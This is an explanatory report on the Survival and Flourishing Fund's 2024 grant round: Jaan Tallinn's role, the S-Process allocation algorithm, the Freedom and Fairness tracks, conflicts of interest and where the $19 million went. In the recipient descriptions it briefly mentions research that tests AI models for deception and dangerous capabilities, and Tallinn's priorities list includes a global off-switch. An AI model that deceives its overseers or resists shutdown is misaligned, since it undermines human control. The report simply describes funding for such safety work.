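# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 main grant round

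## The fund, its donor and what the 2024 call asked for

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises the evaluation of grant applications from organisations concerned with humanity's long-term prospects, many of which work on risks from artificial intelligence. In its 2024 main round, twelve evaluators called Recommenders advised a single donor, the Estonian programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, on which applicants to support. They recommended $19.01 million for 80 listed recipients. SFF expected grants to total $19.86 million because some applicants had already received early grants larger than the amounts the Recommenders settled on. Most of the money went to AI safety (work meant to keep AI systems from causing catastrophic harm) and AI governance (the laws and institutions around those systems).

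SFF calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications and runs the evaluation, and donors then decide where to give. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports work on threats to humanity's survival. Tallinn's donations funded BERI's grant programme. The mathematician Andrew Critch, who co-founded BERI, established SFF with Tallinn's support. He also helped develop the S-Process, which SFF uses to turn evaluators' judgments into dollar amounts. SFF has therefore depended on Tallinn's money from the beginning, although other donors have since joined some of its rounds.

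SFF has little formal legal structure. It keeps a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which legally owns the account and pays out money on advice. It occasionally uses other such accounts. This fits SFF's habit of publishing "recommendations" rather than awards. When it published the results in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), SFF warned that some grants might never happen if Tallinn found them too difficult or slow to finalise.

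### Tallinn and his pledge

Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype and of the file-sharing service Kazaa. According to his biography on the Singapore Conference on AI's site, *Jaan TALLINN* (SCAI, 2023), he also co-founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute and sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety. Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, judged that he had arguably done more about the threat from AI than any other technology investor, including Elon Musk, while being much less well known.

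Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, the AI company. His policy, roughly, is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. Critics object that investing signals approval of a company whose work he thinks is dangerous. He accepts that this criticism is fair when applied to policies rather than single acts, but answers that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money elsewhere, and that his philanthropy is needed most in scenarios where AI progresses fastest.

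The 2024 round fell in the last year of Jaan Tallinn's public pledge to give at least a minimum amount each year from 2020 to 2024 (Tallinn, 2020, *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*). Each year's minimum was 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the Ethereum network's currency. Tallinn reported grants of $4.3 million for 2020, about twice the minimum (Tallinn, 2021, *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview*). In 2021, ether's low was $718.11, which set the minimum at $14.4 million, and he reported grants of $22 million (Tallinn, 2022, *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*).

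By 2024 the lowest price was $2,100 and the floor had risen to $42 million. Tallinn (2025) reported in *Jaan Tallinn’s 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that he gave $51 million that year, plus $2.0 million for administration and philanthropic software. The main round's $19.86 million is a little under two fifths of the $51 million. The comparison is rough because Tallinn counts "endpoint grants", those that reach the organisations doing the work, and a few recipients in the round pass their money on to others.

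### The other two channels

Two other streams of SFF money in 2024 are easy to confuse with the main round. One was a separate competition for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), mechanisms that would let several parties verify what an AI chip is doing and automatically enforce agreed limits on it, without exposing private data. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists the competition's own four Recommenders and three Funders: Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson. The institute's *2024 Grants* confirms its part. SFF expected the competition to distribute $4.1 million, just above its estimate of $1–4 million.

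The other stream was the Initiative Committee, new in 2024. It consists of Tallinn, Critch, the SFF adviser Eric Rogstad and two to five anonymous voters, who approve or reject each grant. The committee takes no applications and instead approaches people and organisations itself, following priorities that Tallinn and Critch wrote. Its 2024 grants total about $16.6 million. The largest, $4 million, went to the Montreal AI institute Mila for a programme called Safe AI for Humanity. The committee also gave $1.3 million to the Center for AI Safety, where Tallinn is on the board, and $1 million to the centre's Action Fund. About $900,000 went to flexHEG prototyping, so even that subject had more than one source of money.

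According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, SFF's two rounds in 2023 came to about $42.3 million, including $9.62 million organised by a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. The three channels of 2024 came to nearly as much, about $40.6 million, but about two fifths of it now went through the committee, to which nobody could apply. An organisation's absence from the main round's list is therefore weak evidence that SFF's donor declined to support it. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI development, is not on that list but received $600,000 from the committee.

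### What Tallinn wanted to fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) began by referring applicants to Tallinn's own guidance on his priorities. His philanthropy primarily aims to reduce existential risks from advanced technologies such as AI. He defends this choice with a test common among effective altruists, which is whether a cause is important, tractable and neglected. He argues that existential risk is important because every other philanthropic cause presupposes that humanity continues. He thinks it is more tractable than a diffuse problem like global warming because relatively few institutions drive technological progress, and he considers it neglected because it still attracts a disproportionately small share of resources. He warned that he would probably not fund popular causes such as education, healthcare and the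 arts, though he did not mean this as a judgment on their worth.

The guidance was more specific about ways to restrain AI development. It named:

- certification of data centres
- speed limits on AI
- liability laws
- labelling requirements
- committees with a power of veto
- a global off-switch

Tallinn left his priorities page unrevised for more than a year, into 2025, and then agreed that it badly needed an update.

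Every item on that list is a rule or an institution. Some, most obviously an off-switch, would need serious engineering, but none is a theoretical problem in aligning an AI system with human intentions. Recommenders did not have to follow the list. Under SFF's general policy, a Funder's priorities guide the evaluators, who may still support applications outside them and "will sometimes do so".

### Freedom and fairness

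SFF added a second layer of guidance in 2024 by splitting the round into tracks, each with its own panel of Recommenders and its own budget. The Main Track was the old process under a new name. It had six Recommenders, an estimated $3–10 million and no list of objectives. SFF said it gave this track a larger budget because it hoped the grants would serve freedom, fairness and "many other values" at once. The Freedom Track and the Fairness Track were new, and each had three Recommenders and an estimated $1–3 million. SFF estimated $5–15 million for the whole round, with the upper figure slightly below the $16 million total of the tracks' upper estimates.

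SFF's call briefly defines the two values. Fairness means that accidents such as the circumstances of a person's birth do not decide how that person's life can go, where society could prevent it. Freedom means that people, alone or in groups, can pursue their own goals "without fear of arbitrary interference" from the powerful. The first is close to luck egalitarianism, the view that nobody should be worse off through bad luck alone, and the second resembles the republican idea of freedom as the absence of domination. SFF connects both values to AI, which it says could spread opportunity widely, or let people who already hold an advantage entrench it and push the burdens onto everyone else. AI also makes authority easier to exercise, in SFF's account, which helps anyone who wants to control others.

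For the Freedom Track, SFF sought applications with three objectives:

- protecting freedom of speech in a meaningful form, which takes account of whether anyone will hear the speech when attention is so scarce
- preserving other individual liberties, such as privacy, private property and freedom of association, with a pointer to the basic liberties of the philosopher John Rawls
- maintaining the sovereignty of self-governing territories, so that humanity can try out different ways of regulating technology, within the bounds of human rights and without harm to other territories

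The Fairness Track had four:

- empowering the global majority with regard to the uses, risks and benefits of AI
- anticipating and resisting monopolistic practices in the development and control of advanced AI
- preventing needless conflicts and abuses of power that arise from unfair discrimination
- securing inclusive and diverse representation in power over AI governance, in access to the technology and in the benefits of services built on it

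SFF argued against leaving all this to one panel because, in the current political climate, either the left or the right ends up as the main champion of certain values. A panel that looks for bipartisan consensus will then under-represent those values, even where everyone would benefit. SFF said that separate panels, made up of people who "specifically espouse" the value in question, would give its strong proponents a fair hearing.

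SFF denied that this made one track right-wing and the other left-wing. It regards the two values as compatible and says they only happen to look partisan within today's political frameworks. It adds that a strong proponent of either might have to oppose a party line, since lasting change often needs centrist or bipartisan agreement. The argument is coherent, but it depends heavily on the choice of Recommenders. SFF draws up the list of candidates with the Funder, and the call gives no test for distinguishing devotion to fairness from devotion to the politics that usually accompanies it. SFF has kept the arrangement since, and its *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* (2026) repeats the definitions and reasoning almost word for word.

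Tallinn's guidance and the seven objectives explained at length what the money was for, but gave applicants almost no direction on which research questions to work on. The call was broad, with themes but no list of open problems like one a scientific funding programme might set out, and it did not require anyone to deliver a particular result. A policy group concerned with AI monopolies could point to a line in the text that described its work, while a mathematician studying the foundations of rational agency had no such line and had to hope that some Recommender already thought the work mattered to human survival.

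Applicants could flag their application for the Freedom or the Fairness panel, which drew that panel's attention to it, but all three panels could consider every eligible application.

### Getting into the round

Applicants had until the end of 1 July 2024, Pacific time, to apply, after SFF extended the deadline once. They had to complete a long-form application and a shorter "rolling" one and, for the first time, request a Speculation Grant. SFF discarded any application without this request. Late applications rolled over to the next round. Charities could apply, and so could for-profit companies, if they were in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom or Australia.

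A Speculation Grant is a quick early grant made outside the S-Process. Each grantor has their own budget and decides alone. SFF cautions in its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* that the grantors' choices may not match its long-term vision, since no committee representing the fund has made them. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* describes a device called "impact futures", which raises or lowers a grantor's budget according to how highly the S-Process later values their grants. Grantors who want more to give away therefore have some reason to back what the Recommenders are likely to favour.

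Before 2024, these grants were mainly a way to distribute money quickly. In 2024 they also controlled entry to the round. An applicant who received one was guaranteed a place, and every Recommender had to at least skim the application. Grantors had until 17 July, a little over two weeks after the deadline, to make grants that counted for this round. A small grant from a single grantor was enough, and many of the eventual recipients had received only $10,000 or $20,000 this way.

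SFF's call is slightly inconsistent about whether applicants needed a Speculation Grant. One passage makes the grant a prerequisite for taking part, but the advice to Recommenders allows them to evaluate applications without one. The results suggest that the looser rule applied in practice. Nine of the 80 recipients have no Speculation Grant listed, including university groups at Brown, Berkeley and Vanderbilt. The Fairness panel backed eight of the nine. The most likely explanation is that the Speculation Grantors, who had been picking projects for earlier rounds without a fairness theme, knew little about this field, and that the Fairness Recommenders sought out applicants themselves, since SFF allowed Recommenders to solicit applications.

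## How twelve evaluators' judgments became grant amounts

Six of the twelve Recommenders let the Survival and Flourishing Fund publish their names. Three were on the Main Track: Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten; Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours; and Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus and earlier led the AI Objectives Institute. Nell Watson, a researcher in AI ethics, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, were on the Freedom Track. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models), was on the Fairness Track. Three Recommenders on the Main Track, one on Freedom and two on Fairness stayed anonymous.

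### From opinions to curves

Each Recommender gave the applications marginal utility functions, which are curves showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The curves normally slope down, because an organisation spends its first dollars on what it needs most. Their units are arbitrary at this stage, since the software only compares each Recommender's curves with one another.

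The Recommenders then argued about the numbers. As the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained for an earlier round, the software calculates a provisional table of grants from everyone's curves, and the Recommenders discuss it, revise their curves and run the simulation again. They choose topics for discussion by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many as they like. Their inputs become final at the end of the last meeting.

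Tallinn, as the Funder, also drew a curve for each Recommender. Each curve describes how much he values giving that person the next dollar to direct, and together the curves determine the Recommenders' budgets. In one 2021 round, the largest budget was about twice the smallest. The curves can also extend past the money available. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), SFF continued along them to simulate an extra $5 million and show other donors where more money would go.

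*Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (Mowshowitz, 2024) describes the last step, in which software cycles through the Recommenders. On each turn, a Recommender's next $1,000 goes to the application where it would add the most value according to that person's curves, given what everyone has allocated so far. This continues until the budgets run out.

### A worked example

Take two invented Recommenders, A with $100,000 and B with $40,000, and three applicants.

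- A values the first dollar to X at 10, falling in a straight line to 0 at $100,000, and the first dollar to Y at 5, also falling to 0 at $100,000.
- B values the first dollar to Z at 8, falling to 0 at $80,000, and the first dollar to X at 6, falling to 0 at $60,000.

All of A's money goes to X at first. Once X has $50,000, A values the next dollar to X at 5, the same as the first dollar to Y, and from then on A's money is split to keep those values equal. A's money runs out when X has about $67,000 and Y has about $33,000, at which point A values the next dollar to either at about 3.3.

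All of B's money goes to Z, because A's funding of X lowers the value B places on giving X more. By the time B has put $20,000 into Z, A has put $20,000 into X, and B values X's next dollar at only 4. X stays behind Z for the rest of B's turns. If B were alone in the round, B would start splitting money between Z and X after the first $20,000, when Z's value had dropped to 6, and would finish with $30,000 in Z and $10,000 in X.

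| Applicant | A alone | B alone | A and B taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $67,000 | $10,000 | $67,000 |
| Y | $33,000 | $0 | $33,000 |
| Z | $0 | $30,000 | $40,000 |

B likes X but gives it nothing because A has already paid for it. A zero in a track's column of SFF's results can therefore mean either that the panel saw little value in the applicant or that others had already funded it.

The example also shows how a Recommender could game the process. Suppose A pretends to want $40,000 for Y before anything else. B, seeing X unfunded, puts $10,000 into it, and A tops X up afterwards. X ends with $70,000, Y with $40,000 and Z with only $30,000. A has gained $10,000 for the applicants A favours at the expense of those B favours.

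A Recommender can do something similar without intending to deceive. Mowshowitz strongly marked down programmes that recruit and train people, partly because he expected other Recommenders to rate them highly. He also gave less weight to large grants for organisations that could raise money elsewhere. His example was METR, which tests the capabilities of advanced AI models and whose budget he thought was rapidly outgrowing SFF's. The software already adjusts for money that other Recommenders have allocated, so a Recommender who also guesses at their choices risks counting that money twice. Guessing about donors outside the round makes more sense, because the software doesn't account for their money unless a Recommender builds it into the curves.

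### The simulated thirteenth evaluator and the Funder's last word

SFF also ran a Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator whose curves are the equally weighted average of the evaluators' curves. It accounted for $1.69 million, or about 9%, of the total recommended. In the example above, the first dollar would have an average value of 8 for X, 4 for Z and 2.5 for Y. Z is B's favourite, but A's indifference halves its score. Averaging therefore favours applicants with broad support over those that one evaluator loves, while turn-taking does roughly the opposite.

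It also gives Recommenders a reason to score applicants they won't fund themselves. Mowshowitz therefore ranked every application, including the majority that he thought had very little chance of getting money from him.

Tallinn could then make final adjustments to the amounts. SFF's table has columns for the three tracks and the Synthetic Mean but none for his changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether or where he made any. He could also fund organisations that the process had not endorsed.

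### What the figures in brackets mean

Most recipients in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table have a second figure in brackets beside their total. This is their Speculation Grant, which counts towards the recommendation. If an organisation has already received a Speculation Grant of Y dollars and the recommendation is Z, the fund pays a further max(0, Z − Y). Palisade Research, for example, had a recommendation of $586,000 and a Speculation Grant of $230,000, which left $356,000 in new money. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, had a recommendation of $513,500, but it had already received $420,000 of that.

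Recipients don't have to return money if their early grant exceeds the recommendation. The Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University had the largest excess. The round recommended $32,000 for it ($4,000 from Main, $8,000 from Fairness and $20,000 from the Synthetic Mean), but it had already received $480,000, so it kept that and got nothing more. Seven recipients had early grants above their recommendations. The excess comes to $0.85 million, which is the whole gap between the round's two totals, and more than half of it went to the Australian lab.

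SFF refills Speculation Grantors' budgets according to how much the Recommenders value their grants, so a grant they value very little brings little back. SFF sets the most valuable dollar in the round at $1, scores every Speculation Grant against it, and scales the scores so that the refills add up to a total that Tallinn chooses. In SFF's example, a grantor with a $200,000 budget makes a $50,000 grant, which the Recommenders' curves value at $33,000. With a scaling factor of 3, the grantor gets back $99,000 and ends with $249,000.

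### What the work was like

Mowshowitz could compare the round with 2021, when he had also been a Recommender. That year he found few great opportunities and had enough money for all the good ones he saw. In 2024 there were more than twice as many applications, their quality was higher, and his budget ran out before he had funded even the applicants he was most enthusiastic about.

Each Recommender had well over 100 applications to evaluate but no more time than before. They had three or four three-hour meetings, with reading and interviews in between. On the order of $1 million depended on Mowshowitz's decisions alone. He read most applications once, looked at some of the linked documents, and moved on if nothing stood out. Even the applicants he investigated most thoroughly usually got only 30 to 60 minutes on the phone. He wrote that Anthropic's AI model Claude helped only to a limited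 extent.

The tracks made it harder to divide up the reading among the twelve evaluators, because Freedom Recommenders could share notes only with the two other people on their panel. The organisers told them to give freedom some emphasis without ignoring other factors. Mowshowitz found few applications with a strong freedom argument. He ranked those higher but still funded what he thought were the best causes overall.

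Under this pressure he relied on signals that are hard to fake. He was most confident when someone he trusted worked on a project or vouched for it, or when he could verify an impressive piece of work himself. He admitted that this favors insiders. He tried to correct for it but thought he had probably not done enough, and he did not know how to solve the problem within this structure. He still advised outsiders to apply, because applying takes so little effort compared with what they might receive.

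I find no reason in his account to think other Recommenders escaped the problem.

 They had the same hours and at least as many applications to get through, and a personal recommendation saves anyone time.

### Asking for more

After the 2021 round, Mowshowitz wrote publicly that the process rewarded organisations for requesting large sums and for telling an easily understood story linking them to credible people. In 2024 he saw many applications that did this, often asking for far more than the applicant had ever spent.

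The old software had encouraged large requests. Recommenders described each curve with three inputs: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money was useless, and how much the curve bent in between. Suppose a Recommender thinks an organisation called Acme should get $100,000 and no more. If the curve is a straight line ending at $100,000, each of the last 10,000 dollars is worth at most a tenth as much as the first dollar, and almost any other applicant will outrank Acme for that money. If Acme instead asks for $500,000 and the Recommender extends the line to match, the 100,000th dollar is still worth 80% as much as the first, which makes even the first $100,000 easier to get.

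In 2024, Recommenders could build each curve from several straight segments, so they could value an organization's first $100,000 very highly and everything after it at almost nothing, however much it had requested. Mowshowitz also went through the applications once solely to check whether the requests were reasonable, and tried to reward modest ones. He guessed that asking for somewhat more still helped applicants on average, but much less than before, and said it had backfired with at least one Recommender.

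### Is one champion enough?

SFF says it designed the process to favour applicants that at least one Recommender is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes. Mowshowitz also thought that success depends mostly on finding a champion. The published table largely supports this. Of the 80 recipients, 36 got all their recommended money from a single track, and another 18 got theirs from one track and the Synthetic Mean. Only three (FAR AI, the Tarbell Fellowship and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience) received money from all three tracks.

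These counts are of panels, though, each with three or six members. MATS Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, received $639,000 from the Main Track alone, which could reflect enthusiasm from one evaluator or from six. As the worked example showed, the zeros in its other columns do not prove that anyone disliked it.

Recommenders have no veto over each other's money, so open opposition from two of them did not block a recommendation for the Charter Cities Institute. SFF marks a grant with an asterisk for each Recommender who wants to disown it publicly, and this one has two. The recommended amount was $119,000, all from the Freedom Track.

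Applicants could get funded without a champion, through mild support across the panels, but this was rare and the amounts were small. History Lab, Pour Demain and The Future Society received a combined $194,000 from the Synthetic Mean alone, about 1% of the money recommended.

In principle, this arrangement should suit risky projects, since they need to convince only one person. But Mowshowitz found it hard to get people to take enough risks, and he blamed the pressure on organisations to justify their existence every time they seek more money. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-Process and heads Lightcone Infrastructure, said in the podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that his best guess was that SFF had been too risk-averse about the kinds of grants it allows. If he is right, improving the algorithm would not remove this constraint, because it lies outside the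 algorithm.

### Conflicts of interest

SFF published no conflict-of-interest disclosures with the 2024 results. In 2021, Recommenders declared their conflicts at the start and the group voted on them. A Recommender with a conflict could not direct money to the organisation and stayed out of the discussion about it, except to answer questions. Other Recommenders could still fund it, so a conflict did little to hurt an applicant's chances.

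In 2024, the Freedom Track recommended a $33,000 grant to the Balsa Policy Institute, which was founded by Mowshowitz, one of the track's three Recommenders. If the 2021 rule still applied, the track's other two members allocated the money. SFF's table combines the three members' allocations, so it doesn't show whether this happened, and Mowshowitz's essay on the round does not discuss Balsa.

The AI Objectives Institute, which Turan used to lead, received $538,000. None of that came from the Main Track, where he was a Recommender. Outsiders cannot check the six anonymous Recommenders' affiliations against grants in this way. SFF allows Recommenders to publish their own inputs if they protect colleagues' anonymity and applicants' privacy.

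Speculation Grants raise the same issue. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) excludes a Recommender's curves when it scores early grants that the Recommender made as a grantor. Its public list of grantors, updated in February 2025, includes Mowshowitz, Watson, Solaiman and Turan. It also includes people who run recipient organisations, among them Habryka and Seth Lazar, the philosopher who leads the Australian lab. SFF does not publish who approved which grant, and the list postdates the round, so it is not evidence that anyone funded their own organisation.

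### What has changed since

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) introduced matching pledges, under which Tallinn promises money on condition that the recipient raises some from other donors. Applicants chose a matching rate between 0.25 and 4. At a rate of 2, an organisation with a $100,000 pledge must raise $50,000 to collect all of it. The algorithm gave applicants who accepted a pledge a boost that took account of the outside money they would have to raise. Matching pledges made up about $9.7 million of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025.

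The boundaries between tracks also weakened, and by 2025 a track's name was a poor guide to what its members funded. Freedom Recommenders directed $13.99 million that year, compared with an estimate of $2–4 million, while applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million. The 2025 panel also included two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, both on the Main Track. The panel recommended $1.607 million for MIRI, 97% of it from the Freedom Track.

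For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund added three theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Each has its own specialist Recommenders and an estimated $2–4 million. Tallinn is the Funder for these and the main round.

Lightcone Commons, a separate venture that Habryka announced in 2026, uses the same method. Its initial backers include Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and a major funder of AI safety, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of funders in the field. Lightcone Commons aims to take less of applicants' and evaluators' time and to run four rounds a year. Its first round allowed two months between the application deadline and the recommendations, whereas an SFF round takes six to eight months in all. Lightcone Commons has since decided its first-round grants. Donors can join or leave at any time without committing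 money in advance.

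## Where the $19 million was directed

The round's recommendations totaled $19.01 million. Speculation Grants had already covered $3.99 million of that, which left Tallinn $15.02 million to pay. With the $0.85 million in excess early grants, the total was $19.86 million. SFF had estimated $5–15 million, so even the $19.01 million was about a quarter above the top of the range.

Four recipients accounted for about half of the $3.99 million. One of them, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, had received $1.12 million before the Recommenders finished, so the $1.62 million recommended for it included only $501,000 in new money.

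The Survival and Flourishing Fund also broke down the recommended money by panel. The four parts add up to $19.02 million because of rounding.

| Source | Recommended | SFF's estimate | Recipients | Largest single amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $11.78 million | $3–10 million | 46 | $1,508,000 (Center for AI Safety Action Fund) |
| Freedom Track | $3.29 million | $1–3 million | 43 | $353,000 (Global Shield) |
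| Fairness Track | $2.26 million | $1–3 million | 14 | $419,000 (AI Objectives Institute) |
| Synthetic Mean | $1.69 million | none | 43 | $119,000 (AI Objectives Institute) |

### The thirteen largest recommendations

Thirteen organisations had recommendations of $500,000 or more. Together they accounted for $9.3 million, or 49% of the total. The median recommendation across all 80 recipients was $143,500.

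| Recipient | Main work | Total | From the Main Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Political advocacy on AI | $1,621,000 | $1,508,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | Research, field building and advocacy | $1,146,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | British think tank on extreme AI and biological risks | $1,083,000 | $1,037,000 |
| MATS Research | Training for AI safety researchers | $639,000 | $639,000 |
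| Palisade Research | Demonstrations of dangerous AI capabilities | $586,000 | $586,000 |
| Safe AI Forum | International AI safety conferences | $580,000 | $545,000 |
| AI Objectives Institute | AI tools for public deliberation | $538,000 | $0 |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | Small grants, often to individuals | $530,000 | $530,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advice and conferences for large donors | $522,000 | $522,000 |
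| Tarbell Fellowship | Journalism about AI | $520,000 | $507,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Technology policy think tank | $518,000 | $388,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | The forum LessWrong and a conference venue | $513,500 | $439,000 |
| AI Futures Project | Forecasts of AI development | $505,000 | $71,000 |

The Recommenders considered who else would fund an organisation, so the size of a recommendation is a poor measure of how good they thought the organisation was. In December 2024, just after serving on the Main Track, Todd wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI* that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By his account, Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including that of many Republican-leaning think tanks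 and the rationality community around LessWrong. It also gave little or nothing to many think tanks outside the United States, which did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation.

Todd guessed that groups in these categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic capital. He estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the SFF round.

Several organisations near the top of the table fit this account. The Foundation for American Innovation leans Republican, Lightcone runs LessWrong, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is British. Todd also noted that the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund were getting no money from Open Philanthropy, which advised Good Ventures on its grants. These five account for $4.88 million, about a quarter of everything recommended, so the round was to some extent filling gaps left by a larger donor.

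### The other 67 recipients

The remaining $9.7 million went to 67 organisations. Sorting them is a judgement call, since many do several things and SFF labels nearly every grant "general support", but policy and law is clearly the largest group, with about two dozen recipients and roughly $4.1 million. Global Shield, which works on government policy for global catastrophes, received $424,000, and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which focuses on the United Nations, received $364,000. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for mandatory safety standards, received $288,000. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which prepares lawsuits over catastrophic risks and defends whistleblowers, received $278,000. Smaller national groups, such as Langsikt in Norway and Good Ancestors Policy in Australia, also received grants.

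Technical groups received about half as much, around $2 million across ten recipients, even counting the more theoretical ones. The largest amounts went to FAR AI, a research organisation that also incubates projects ($383,000), and Timaeus, which works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models ($343,000). Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received $251,000, and METR received $204,000. These are small sums for such organisations; Apollo's budget was in the millions, according to Todd.

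Mowshowitz (2024), in *The Big Nonprofits Post*, gave one reason for the low figure. He had decided that, with limited funds, direct support for machine-learning research was not a high enough priority, partly because outsiders can easily judge such work and other donors should be willing to pay for it. His panel gave METR $2,000 and gave Apollo and Timaeus nothing.

He also marked down training and regranting (giving money to groups that pass it on), on which the panels differed sharply. This work received about $2.27 million, including the grants to the three large recipients in the table above. The Main Track provided $2.15 million of that, which went to MATS, Longview, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, Apart Research (which runs hackathons and research programmes), the regranting platform Manifund, and Impact Academy. The Freedom Track's only contribution was $64,000 for the Talos Network,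 which trains people for careers in European AI policy.

Most of the journalism money went to the Tarbell Fellowship, though Palladium Magazine also received $42,000. The biosecurity groups SecureBio, SecureDNA and Blueprint Biosecurity together received $460,000, or 2.4% of the total. A few recipients had little to do with either subject. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which received $113,000, plans how to feed people after a global catastrophe, and Mowshowitz's Balsa was gathering evidence for repealing the Jones Act, an American shipping law.

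### How the panels differed

The Main Track's recommendations averaged about $256,000, and 30% of its money went to the Center for AI Safety, the Action Fund and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The Freedom Track supported almost as many organisations with less than a third of the money, so its recommendations averaged about $76,000. Seven of the Fairness Track's 14 recipients received 91% of its budget.

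Nearly two thirds of the Fairness money went to organisations that nobody else in the round funded. Four of these recipients were at universities: Emma Pierson's work at Berkeley ($365,000), Brown's AI Governance Lab ($326,000), a machine-learning lab at the University of Rhode Island ($163,000) and Vanderbilt ($38,000). Basis Research Institute received $296,000, JUSTICE $258,000 and the legal group Foxglove $5,000. The Fairness panel shared only three recipients with the Freedom panel and gave them $35,000 in total. Splitting the round into tracks therefore seems to have brought in organisations that a single panel would probably have missed, at least on the fairness side.

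The Freedom Track's recommendations matched the objectives in SFF's call only in part. Fifteen recipients were backed by this panel alone, and some of them fit the objectives closely. The Charter Cities Institute fits the aim of letting self-governing territories experiment with their own rules, and Psychosecurity Ethics ($38,000) organises summits on civil liberties and psychological manipulation by AI. But the panel's two largest recommendations, which together took more than a fifth of its budget, were for Global Shield, which works on catastrophes, and the AI Futures Project, which works on AI forecasting. Others that only this panel backed include the AI Policy Institute ($142,000), which conducts opinion polls on AI, and the Effective Institutions Project ($145,000), which looks for important decision points in AI governance. This pattern fits Mowshowitz's account of his own choices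 on the track.

Mowshowitz put Palisade in his highest confidence category, yet his panel gave it nothing, perhaps because the Main Track was already putting in $586,000.

### How much of it was for AI?

SFF does not publish a breakdown by cause. One outside spreadsheet, based on guesses about each recipient's topic, lists about $15.0 million for AI, $0.6 million for biosecurity and $2.7 million for other work and general policy on global catastrophes. By that count, AI received 82% of the money with a clear label.

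The true share is probably higher. The author left some recipients untagged, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the interpretability group Simplex, both of which work on AI, and put question marks beside others. The spreadsheet also uses an earlier copy of SFF's table, in which recommendations came to $19.39 million. That copy listed Tarbell's $520,000 under the name of the charity that receives its money, and the author counted it as "Other". The biosecurity figure is the most certain because it is the sum of the amounts for four recipients, the three named above and Sentinel.

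The same analyst looked at the 2025 round more thoroughly, checking organisations' websites and estimating a range for those with more than one cause. The analyst's best guess was that $29.4 million of the $34.2 million, or 86%, went to AI.

### Where more money would have gone

*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024), which SFF published for other donors, was the closest SFF came to a wish list. SFF ran the simulation again with $5 million more and then with $10 million more, dividing the extra budget among the Recommenders in proportion to Tallinn's trust in them. It published an amount only if it was at least $100,000 or at least 10% of what the organisation originally requested.

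These were the largest entries, in order of the second scenario:

| Recipient | With $5 million more | With $10 million more |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | $320,000 | $640,000 |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | $280,000 | $550,000 |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | $190,000 | $450,000 |
| MATS Research | $220,000 | $440,000 |
| Palisade Research | $250,000 | $410,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $180,000 | $370,000 |
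| Basis Research Institute | $170,000 | $350,000 |
| Tarbell Fellowship | $190,000 | $340,000 |

Most of the additional money would have gone to organisations already in the round. The only newcomers listed are the Sentience Institute, Niagara University and the University of Louisville, all with small amounts. The published figures add up to about $2.9 million in the first scenario and $8.1 million in the second. The rest presumably fell below the thresholds, so a donor who followed the list exactly would not reproduce the allocation the Recommenders would have made.

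Todd warned that the list was not very reliable, because the Recommenders had put less thought into this margin. This is a serious limitation, since Recommenders draw their curves most carefully where the curves determine real grants, and the list depends on the part just beyond that point.

His own suggestions partly overlap with the list. He agreed about the Center for AI Safety, MATS, Tarbell and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. He thought SecureBio, which received about $250,000, should have had $1 million, but in the simulation it got nothing more from an extra $5 million and only about $110,000 from an extra $10 million. He also recommended considering Lightcone, which was facing a major shortfall and is not on SFF's list, and Non-trivial, a programme for high-school students that had a $1 million funding gap and was not among the round's recipients. He presented all of these as ideas to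 investigate and did not give them a blanket endorsement.

One reader commented on the forum copy of Todd's post that it had convinced them to sell $200,000 more of their OpenAI shares than they otherwise would have, so that they could donate quickly.

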